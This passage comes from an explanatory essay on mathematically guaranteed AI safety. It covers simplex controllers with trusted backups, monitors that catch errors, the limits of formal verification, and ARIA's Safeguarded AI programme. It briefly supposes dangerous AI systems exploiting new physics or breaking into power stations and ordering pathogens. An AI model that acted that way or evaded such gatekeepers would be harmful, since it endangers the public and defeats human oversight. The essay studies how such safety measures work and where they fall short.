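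Ammann's reply uses the same idea. In a *simplex* architecture, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. The prediction is therefore much shorter, and the 10 percent growth hardly matters over two steps.

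Short horizons don't remove the first problem, though. Renewing a guarantee at each of 10,000 steps still gives only a 37 percent probability of avoiding harm throughout if every error is harmful. That probability improves only if the monitor detects errors in time for the backup to act, and it rises to 99 percent if the monitor catches 99 out of 100. The approach therefore depends on a backup controller that works from every state the monitor allows. Braking can serve this purpose for a car, but nobody has an equivalent for an economy.

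### Where the precedent transfers best

The comparison with robust control is strongest when the model error has a firm bound and the system can correct its mistakes quickly and fall back to a safe state.

| Application | What limits the model error | What happens when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall software | The exact meaning of the code, if the hardware works | It blocks the connection |
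| DNA synthesis from an approved list | The machine's design | It refuses the order |
| Power grid control | Circuit physics and component tests | Operators or relays disconnect part of the load |
| Delivery robot | Braking tests and a limit on how fast people move | It stops |
| Personal advice from a chatbot | Nothing known | The person has already read it |
| Geoengineering | Climate physics, with large gaps | Correction may take decades |

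Software is the most favourable case because a program is already close to a mathematical object. In its HACMS project, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But even software has unmodeled dynamics. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

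Ammann largely agrees about the boundaries. The reply recommends the approach for domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots, problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since those systems could act in ways that no current world model contains. Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious, and their examples include medical diagnosis and an AI system that designs ways to stabilize the climate.

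Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about all of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This is a fair criticism of the literature as a whole. Ammann's best answer is that narrow guarantees can still reduce broad risks, because a dangerous AI system can do less damage if it can't break into power stations or order pathogens. That is a good reason to build verified infrastructure, but such infrastructure makes the world more robust to unsafe AI systems without proving that any general-purpose AI system is safe.

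*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes updating the error bound during operation to handle changing environments. In one example, a warehouse robot that has learned its model mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data don't include the forklifts there. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark the route as uncertified until the robot has learned more. This is sensible, but it is also adaptive control, and the Rohrs counterexamples show that a proof for an adapting system can depend on assumptions that every real machine violates. Delgrange presents the idea as a research agenda and acknowledges that current estimates of the model's error are conservative and often assume that the data don't change.

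### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA set out to test much of this in practice. Its programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and will run until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

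The plan has changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning track because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the required skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that track to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

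Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. The 2026 thesis says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the aim is now to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, money is still available for cybersecurity work, and several theory projects have closed while others continue. One continuing strand aims to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains.

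ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But they do postpone the experiment that would have tested the precedent most directly. The first-phase projects on physical systems are running to completion. For one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Neither the thesis nor the programme's main page reports a finished physical system with a measured safety guarantee.

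Both sides expect modelling and specification to be the hardest parts. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems. Ammann's reply reported that AI systems' success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year, and the 2026 thesis says that as proving gets easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore seeks tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

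Control researchers have come closer with physical systems, but the walking robot in the section on predictive control ran without a complete proof. Ammann's table-tennis example also lacks one. Google DeepMind trained a robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but the simulation had no certified error bound, so nobody could have used it to prove that the robot would return a particular ball.
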